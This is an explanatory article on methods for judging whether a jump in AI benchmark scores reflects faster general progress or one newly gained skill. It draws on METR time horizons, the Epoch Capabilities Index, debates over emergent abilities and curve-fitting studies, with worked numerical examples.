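# Telling faster AI progress apart from one newly gained skill when benchmark scores jump

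## What a jump in a benchmark score can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Researchers plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and use the slope of the trend line to estimate the pace of progress. Sometimes a new model scores well above that line. This may mean that AI models have started to improve faster in general, or that this model gained a single skill that earlier models lacked and many of the tasks require. In the second case, the next models may well go back to improving at the old rate.

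A jump of this kind came in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled human needs for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at tasks of about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, was about twelve hours. At the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, the figure would have reached only about six and a half hours. Just seven weeks before the result, METR researcher Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the result made that forecast look too low. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

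Cotra took the result as a sign of fast progress but did not take the number literally. The suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range would mean hardly any jump. Readers also cannot tell from the twelve-hour figure alone whether Opus 4.6 was better at everything or had overcome one obstacle that many of the long tasks shared.

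### How task results become a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks for METR's original measurements, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks range from very easy ones, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to very hard ones, such as speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips, which takes eight hours. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if it met a threshold representing human performance.

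This gives a large table of successes and failures, and its plain average depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in it. Many methods for getting from the table to a trend therefore assume a latent ability: an unobserved quantity, estimated from many task results, that explains why some AI models succeed more often than others. The idea comes from educational testing, where students sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. The standard item-response model (testers call a task an "item") gives the chance of success as

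success = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a = 1, an AI model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance at a task one unit easier. Nobody sets θ, a or b by hand; a computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing the table.

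A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number by applying the same curve to each benchmark as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the task length in METR's tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 broke the record by five points, scoring 174 against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score is above the existing trend and that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they add that the score is "just one data point".

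Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot really capture what an AI model can do. In their data, several Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on a benchmark that involves images. A missing or newly gained skill would show up first in such mismatches, so they are worth watching.

METR uses human time as its measure of difficulty. The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. (How long the AI model itself works is a separate matter; it is often several times faster.) The curve is

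success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness. With a horizon of two hours, β = 1 and natural logarithms, the AI model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. This is the item-response formula with log h in the place of ability and log t in the place of difficulty. The two methods get difficulty from different places, though. Kwa and colleagues mostly timed people, while an item-response model estimates difficulty from the AI models' own successes and failures.

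A predicted success rate of 50% can cover a mix of tasks that an AI model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Something other than length determines which tasks a model always fails, and a missing skill is one possible cause.

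The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A constant slope means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, and noticed that the best AI model they tested, OpenAI's o3, was already above the line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still rapid in November 2026 but had become harder to measure.

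The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR similarly writes, in a note on the method's limits, that it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

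### Acceleration, steps and blockers

Three terms need exact definitions. Suppose that ability has been rising by r units a year.

- General acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate r that shows on tasks with little in common.
- A one-off step is a single rise in level, after which improvement continues at the old rate r.
- A shared blocker is one skill that many tasks require and whose absence makes all of them fail, whatever else the AI model can do. The tasks that depend on the same blocker form a cluster.

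Acceleration and steps are patterns of progress over time, while removing a blocker is a possible cause. It usually produces a one-off step, because the same cluster of tasks can be unlocked only once. But a step can also have a broad cause, such as a better training method, in which case scores on unrelated tasks rise too.

Scores can jump and start rising faster at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress and finds that three are best described by a one-off jump plus a trend two to three times faster. Both changes came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so it is unclear how general the acceleration was.

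### Four explanations for the same jump

A hypothetical developer releases a new AI model every four months and tests each one on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first three models solve 40, 44 and 48 tasks. The fourth solves 70, instead of the 52 expected from the trend.

The most far-reaching explanation is general acceleration, meaning that the developer has found a way to improve its AI models faster. In that case, the fourth model is better at nearly everything, and its 22 extra successes are spread across the benchmark. The fifth model should make another large gain, unless too few unsolved tasks remain.

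Removing a shared blocker can produce exactly the same total. Suppose 25 of the tasks involve reading numbers off a chart, and the first three AI models cannot read charts. All 48 of the third model's successes then come from the other 75 tasks. The fourth model solves 52 of those 75, which is on trend, and 18 of the chart tasks. The fifth will probably solve about four more of the other tasks and a few of the seven remaining chart tasks.

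METR found that AI models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight than on software tasks, partly because of poor perception. A model that learned to see well could suddenly do much better on such tasks without getting any better at programming.

The test may also have changed. Evaluators run an AI model inside a harness, the software that gives it the task and carries out its actions, and they limit its time, its attempts and how much text it may produce. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) attributes the higher score to a different set-up called a Provider Adapter. So the set-up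 alone can raise a score by 37 points, and anyone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score under the standard harness would wrongly credit the newer model with those points.

Broader measures of Astra were much less dramatic. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has it level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 on a general index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a gain of four points on the ECI, from 162 to 166. (Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as results come in, hence the later figure of 169.)

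The remaining explanation is a distorted difficulty scale. If nearly all the tasks are about equally hard, an AI model just below that difficulty solves few of them and one just above it solves most, so a steady rise in ability produces a sudden jump in the score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a benchmark to a sensor that responds well only within a certain range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with equal average difficulty. When an AI model's ECI, a measure of its ability, rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark.

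Lewis (2026) takes this objection much further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Scores can therefore rank AI models but don't show how much better one is than another. On this view, "progress is accelerating" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans partly answers Lewis, but the trend still depends on the choice of tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though both estimates used largely the same AI models. An evaluator can still ask whether progress on one fixed scale has sped up, and whether other reasonable scales show the same change.

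These explanations can all be true at once. In a single release, the developer might teach its AI model to read charts, allow it more time per task and improve its general training. It then makes sense to ask how many of the 22 tasks each cause accounts for.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend on which explanation of the jump is right. If the fourth AI model's gain of 22 tasks is the new normal, the next model will solve about 92 tasks in four months. If the jump came from removing a blocker and progress is back to four tasks per release, the developer's models will solve only about 86 after sixteen months. Real forecasts are just as sensitive. METR points to a well-known forecasting model in which changing one assumption, about how quickly the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

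Some safety thresholds are also tied to the pace of progress, and Anthropic has one for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, states that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the possible speed-up at a factor of two. Governments face the same difficulty. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute could not yet say whether a leap in cyber test results was an isolated break or a faster trend.

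People who mistake a one-time gain for faster progress will expect later advances too soon, while those who make the opposite mistake will have less time to prepare safeguards than they think. A one-time gain can also be dangerous if lacking the new skill was what had kept an AI model from doing serious harm.

An evaluator can first check whether later AI models kept up the faster pace, then rule out changes in the test conditions and the difficulty scale. The evaluator can then examine which tasks the AI model newly solved, what those tasks share, and whether a statistical model with a separate shared skill fits the results better than one with general ability alone. Reading failed attempts and supplying the suspected missing skill to an older AI model can confirm that its absence was holding back scores. Results on unrelated tasks then show how far the improvement extends beyond the tasks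 that share the skill.

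## How one missing skill holds back many tasks

Many skills come in degrees. An AI model may read one chart in ten correctly, but the chart-reading example assumed that a model either has the skill or lacks it. A second invented benchmark allows for partial skill and can be used to calculate how much a single skill can add to a score.

### A benchmark of 100 tasks

Every task in this benchmark has a general part, such as understanding the request and writing code that runs. For 60 ordinary tasks, that is enough. The other 40 also require a particular skill, S, and so form a cluster. An AI model gets the general part of a task right with probability g, and gets S right with probability s. Suppose the two are independent, so that trouble with the general part doesn't make trouble with S any more likely. The chance of solving a cluster task is then g × s, and the expected score is

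score = 60g + 40gs

The old AI model has g = 0.5 and s = 0.1. On average it solves 30 ordinary tasks and 2 cluster tasks, or 32 in all. The new AI model scores 48. Its developer may have raised only s, to 0.9, or only g, to 0.75, or raised both by smaller amounts.

| AI model | g | s | Ordinary tasks solved (of 60) | Cluster tasks solved (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
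| New, with skill S | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| New, better in general | 0.75 | 0.1 | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| New, some of both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 36 | 12 | 48 |

A gain in S leaves the average number of ordinary tasks solved at 30 and raises the cluster average from 2 to 18. A general improvement raises the ordinary average from 30 to 45 but the cluster average only from 2 to 3. On a single run, the ordinary count would typically differ from its average by about four tasks, which is too little to confuse 30 with 45 but enough to make 30 and 36 hard to tell apart.

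Because the formula multiplies g by s, general ability cannot make up for a lack of S. In an item-response model with a single ability, by contrast, a strong enough AI model passes any task. Under this formula, an AI model with a perfect g and an s of 0.1 would solve all 60 ordinary tasks but only 4 of the 40 that need S.

The gain from S also runs out quickly. Once s has reached 0.9, perfecting it raises the score by only 2 points, to 50. The AI model that improved in general has more room left, because perfecting g would add 16 points, or raising s to 0.9 instead would add 24.

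After the jump, however, the score rises by more points per release than it did before. Suppose g increases by 0.05 with every release. Before the AI model learned S, this added 3.2 points per release. With s at 0.9 it adds 4.8, because general progress now raises the score on the cluster as well. An evaluator who counts points would see the score rising 50% faster, although the developer is improving g at the same rate as before. Measuring percentage increases avoids this mistake, since the score rises by 10% in both cases (3.2 on 32, and 4.8 on 48).

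In the mixed case, an evaluator who knows which tasks need S can separate the two causes using the results. The model solves 36 of the 60 ordinary tasks, so g is 0.6. It solves 12 of the 40 tasks that need S, a rate of 0.3. That rate is g times s, so s is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5.

Even then, some of the 16 extra points can't be assigned to a single cause. The rise in g alone would have added 6.4 points, and the rise in s alone would have added 8. The remaining 1.6 points come from cluster tasks that the AI model could solve only because both had improved. The rise in s therefore accounts for 8 to 9.6 points, depending on whether those tasks count towards it.

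### Breakthroughs and scoring rules

Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether AI models gain abilities suddenly. That year, 450 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models, and used it to compare models of different sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on others performance stayed near zero and then shot up, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 suddenly became able to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

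According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the BIG-bench researchers, tasks that rely on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules. An August 2022 paper called such abilities "emergent", meaning that small AI models lack them, large ones have them, and extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted them.

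*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known objection. A language model writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability of roughly p^L. (The tokens aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation fits the observed pattern.) For a five-digit answer, the chance of getting every digit right is 3% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8, and 77% when p is 0.95. The average number of wrong digits falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden new ability when the scoring gives no partial credit.

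Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared abruptly. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must change to correct an answer. They also generated more test questions and found that the small versions sometimes got complete answers right. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

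"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match, neither of which gives partial credit. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which also depends on how much probability the model gave to the right option.

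Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37, even though it is close. Wei adds that scores on some tasks still jump when the scorer gives partial credit, and that nobody had been able to use improvement on smooth measures to predict when exact answers would come. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), a later attempt at prediction, supports that last point. It reports that edit distance correlates poorly with exact success on a word-unscrambling task. The paper's own alternative measure also correlated poorly, so even a precise forecast of it would be little help in predicting exact answers.

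Other work has found jumps even in smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks AI models' performance on two large sets of exam questions during training. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score began to improve only when a model's loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a small language model's behaviour changed abruptly at the same point in training.

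There is also a dispute about what counts as a jump. To look for jumps across BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that the BIG-bench researchers had devised. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives it as

B = I / √median(d²)

where I is the gap between the best and worst results (negative if performance falls with size) and the d's are the changes from each size to the next. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that the threshold for this score was too strict. Four AI models of increasing size might score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, the middle one is 10, and B is 85/10 = 8.5. That is below the threshold, though most people would call the last change a jump.

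Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the scoring rule can make steady progress look like a sudden gain, and this explains many of the reported cases, but the later results make it unlikely to explain all of them. Neither side's evidence shows that a jump on some group of tasks must come from a separate skill. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes six breakthrough tasks from BIG-bench on which performance rose sharply once the AI models had become good enough at predicting text in general. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the scoring rule first, then checking whether the jump persists with a different prompt or subset of tasks and whether an internal mechanism is behind it.

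### Tasks with many steps

Scoring rules matter so much because many tasks are a series of steps that must all succeed. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre. The post accepts that partial credit would make many of the curves smooth, but does not conclude that the jumps are an illusion. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin the result, so the relevant measure is the chance that every step succeeds. Researchers often don't know the steps until an AI model has solved the task, which makes the jump hard to predict even when progress on each step is smooth.

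If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities:

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If an AI model has a 95% chance of success on each of nine steps in a task and a 10% chance on the tenth, it completes the whole task about 6% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 10%, whereas bringing the weak step up to 95% would raise it to about 60%. If many tasks contain the same weak step, it holds all of them back.

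But a jump on long tasks can also occur when no step is especially weak. Suppose S in the 100-task benchmark is a sequence of 20 equally hard steps rather than one skill. For s to go from 0.1 to 0.9, reliability on each step only has to rise from about 89% to 99.5%. The AI model just makes fewer mistakes on steps it could already do, which raises its scores most on long tasks.

Shorter tasks help to separate these two cases. The same rise in reliability would lift success on five-step tasks from 56% to 97%. If the AI model had instead overcome a single weak step, success on tasks without that step would not have changed. An evaluator who sees a jump only among the longest tasks therefore needs to check shorter ones before concluding that the long tasks shared a missing skill. This check works only if the old AI model didn't already solve nearly all the short tasks.

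### Many sudden gains in a smooth total

If AI models learn many skills suddenly, it may seem odd that their overall performance usually improves smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that neural networks learn in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most widely useful quanta first, and larger networks with more training data also learn less widely useful ones.

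The mathematics is simplest if each prediction depends on only one quantum. Say that the k-th most common quantum is relevant to a share p_k of all predictions, where

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

so a few quanta are very common and a great many are rare. Learning a quantum reduces the error on the predictions that need it from b to a. When the network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining excess error is b − a times the combined share of all those it hasn't learned. Adding up the shares from n + 1 onwards gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a smooth curve. If α is 1, for example, doubling the number of quanta halves the excess error. Each quantum still arrives all at once, but after the first few, none of them matters much to the average. The eleventh is relevant to only about 0.5% of predictions.

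Michaud and colleagues built a small test case in which they knew what the separate skills were. It had 500 puzzles, and in each one a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. Some puzzles were far more common in the training data than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, once they had enough parameters or data, and learned the common ones first, but the average error over all 500 fell smoothly.

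The results were less tidy for real language. Michaud and colleagues compared different sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about ten million tokens of text. For some tokens, the error dropped sharply at one size. They call these predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. For most tokens, the error fell at several sizes, which suggests that the prediction is polygenic and draws on several quanta. The same idea could explain the two patterns in BIG-bench. A task would improve steadily if it uses many quanta that models learn at widely separated stages, and break through if it depends on one quantum or several learned at about the same stage.

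The theory may not be right about everything AI models learn. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that all learning is discrete, and concede that a single smooth process might explain gradual progress more simply. They also had only one training run for each size of Pythia, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. A smooth total is weak evidence either way, because many small jumps and gradual learning would both produce one.

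### When the total jumps too

On the 100-task benchmark, suddenly learning one skill makes the total jump noticeably only if many tasks need that skill. The jump equals the number of tasks that need the skill, times g, times the rise in s. For S, that is 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16 points. Suppose instead that the 40 tasks depend on 20 different skills, with two tasks for each. Learning one skill then adds only 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 points. If the developer's AI models learn four of these skills per release, the total rises by a steady 3.2 points each time and takes five releases to gain 16 points, which hides the fact that each skill was learned suddenly.

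This smoothing depends on the skills being small and arriving at different times. It fails when a large share of the tasks need the same skill, which can easily happen in a benchmark. Training text covers so many subjects that one skill rarely changes an AI model's average error much, but a benchmark may have a hundred tasks, 40 of which share a setting or a tool. The model's error on ordinary text can then fall smoothly while its benchmark score jumps.

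The smoothing also fails if many different skills arrive in the same release. If all 20 came at once, perhaps because the developer trained a much larger AI model, the score would rise by 16 points just as it did for S. But these tasks would have no missing skill in common, and the cause would be much closer to a general improvement. A jump within a group of tasks is thus not enough to establish a shared blocker. (Tasks can also fall together simply because they are about equally difficult.)

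### Looking for the skills inside AI models

Later researchers have looked for sudden gains inside smooth averages. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and tracked its error on each digit of the answer. They first grouped predictions whose errors fell in similar ways during training. This roughly separated the digit positions but failed to isolate the skill of carrying a one. Even in the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the predictions involved it. A digit that involves a carry also requires ordinary addition, so its error reflects progress on both skills.

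Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each change in error according to the direction in which the network's parameters had moved, and grouped the predictions again. Predictions that involved carrying now made up 97% of one group. In a second network, trained on Wikipedia articles, the method found grammatical patterns, some with sudden gains that the ordinary error curves did not show. The networks had only 9 million and 40 million parameters, and applying the method to large AI models would take a lot of computation. Still, the addition result shows a risk in sorting benchmark tasks by their scores alone, because the scores of tasks that share a missing skill may not change together if the tasks also depend on other things.

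*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that an AI model can have nearly everything a task requires and still fail because it lacks one piece. The researchers examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters at many points during training. In simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly. The rise coincided with changes in the network's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on for its next prediction. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump and left the rest of the network unchanged, they recovered most of the improvement.

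Chance also played a part. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten training runs for each AI model size, which differed in their random starting values. The ability appeared at different times in different runs. It appeared in every run of the two largest sizes, but never in some runs of the smaller ones. If the same holds for harder skills in today's much larger models, one model could have a skill that an equally capable model lacks, and a jump from one release to the next might be partly luck. The experiments covered only simple abilities in small models, so how much luck matters for frontier models is unknown.

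Skills may also depend on each other, which the quantization model leaves out. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence rather than independently. Its prediction of how performance improves with size and training time seems to fit published results better, though not all of them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrower skill.

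On the 100-task benchmark, the gain from S therefore stops at 50 points only if no other skill depends on S. Suppose 20 of the ordinary tasks that the AI model still fails require a second skill that it can learn only after S. The next release might then bring a second jump, and two jumps in a row would be hard to tell apart from faster progress.

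## Is it a one-off step or a faster trend?

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new AI model released six months after the last one scores 10 points higher instead of the expected 5. A one-off step of 5 points on top of the existing trend would produce this result. So would a doubling of the rate to 20 points a year, or a step of 2.5 points combined with an increase in the rate to 15 points a year.

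One result cannot settle the matter because it is a single number and the evaluator has two unknowns, the size of the step and the new rate. Call the step J, the old rate r and the new rate r′. At a time t years after the last on-trend model, the score is above the old line by

excess = J + (r′ − r)t

The first new model has t = 0.5, and infinitely many pairs of J and r′ would give it an excess of 5. Those pairs lead to different predictions for later models.

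| Time since the last on-trend model | Old trend | Step of 5 points | Doubled rate | Step of 2.5 and rate of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +5 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 12 months | +10 | +15 | +20 | +17.5 |
| 18 months | +15 | +20 | +30 | +25 |

After a one-off step, later models stay 5 points above the old line. If the rate has doubled, the gap grows to 10 points after six more months and 15 after twelve.

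The evaluator also has to fit the new results with a line that allows for a step. Suppose the 5-point step is what really happened, but the evaluator fits an unbroken line that bends at the last on-trend model. Because this line cannot jump, it climbs more steeply instead. The best fit to the three results in the step column rises by 14.3 points a year, which looks like a 43% acceleration even though the true rate has not changed. Letting the line jump as well as bend removes the error.

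### How long an evaluator has to wait

Real scores are not exact, since a slightly different set of tasks would have given a different result. Epoch AI publishes a range for most scores on the ECI. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation, or typical error, of about two points.

Suppose the scores in the example have errors of that size, a new model comes out every six months, and the evaluator knows the old rate well from a long history. To allow for a step, the evaluator estimates the new rate only from the new models, starting with the one that jumped. The uncertainty of that estimate is

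standard error = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of one score, the tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they believe it.

| Time since the jump | New models | Standard error of the new rate | Doubling of the rate, in standard errors | 50% rise in the rate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
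| 6 months | 2 | 5.7 points a year | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 3 | 2.8 points a year | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 4 | 1.8 points a year | 5.6 | 2.8 |

So six months is too short to confirm even a doubling, but a year is usually enough. Confirming a 50% rise takes about eighteen months. More frequent releases help only a little. With a new model every three months, the standard error after a year falls only from 2.8 to 2.5, because the two lines take time to move apart.

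These waits are somewhat optimistic, because AI models differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the trend, which scatters their scores around the line by more than the measurement error. The jump itself may also be luck. A score at least 5 points too high is 2.5 standard deviations or more above the line. Chance produces one in about 0.6% of releases, so the probability of seeing at least one in twenty releases is 12%. People tend to ask about acceleration just after such a result. If it was luck, the next model's score will fall back towards the old line.

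Time horizons are even noisier. *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, quotes METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, which is about three and a half doublings, or fifteen months of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. Comparisons between AI models are more precise than this interval suggests, because the models all attempt the same tasks and share some of the error, but a single horizon is still very weak evidence about whether the slope has changed.

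### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

By April 2026 there were enough later models to examine the jump that came with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI used four measures in its study of acceleration:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, using an item-response model
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark

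For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves for the score y at time t.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest |
| Bent line | a straight line that may change slope once, if the data justify it |
| Slight acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
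| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit past results more closely, even if it doesn't describe the real trend. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results, compared its predictions with the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last result used in each fit.

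They also prepared the data in four ways, for example using only record-setting models, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One version filled in the days between records with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. They also left out individual results or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would then fit best. The broad conclusions held in all of these checks.

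The reasoning split, with its jump and a slope two to three times steeper, predicted best across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On individual measures, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the evidence for faster progress is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. The shape matters a great deal for forecasts because two straight lines imply a steady new rate, while a hyperbola implies that progress will soon grow without limit.

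None of the eight curves was a pure step, meaning a jump between two parallel lines. The slopes in the reasoning split differed even though nothing forced them to, which is good evidence against a step alone. A direct comparison with parallel lines would have been better evidence.

More recent figures from Epoch AI show the same pattern. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The figures also show the jump. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model at the time, scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, that gap equals more than a year of progress.

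An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The date may be this early because the two segments of the fitted trend line had to meet. If one segment rises at 6 points a year and the next at 14, a jump of only about 3 points in September would move their meeting point back to April. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

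WeirdML V2 was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

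If the exception is real, the faster progress was not fully general. In programming and mathematics, which dominate the other three measures, a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to get them right. Within a few months, developers had begun to train with more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI could not say which of these changes was responsible for the faster progress.

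### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next suspected acceleration came in late 2025, and the main evidence for it is from one company. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR spent eleven weeks on the review and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

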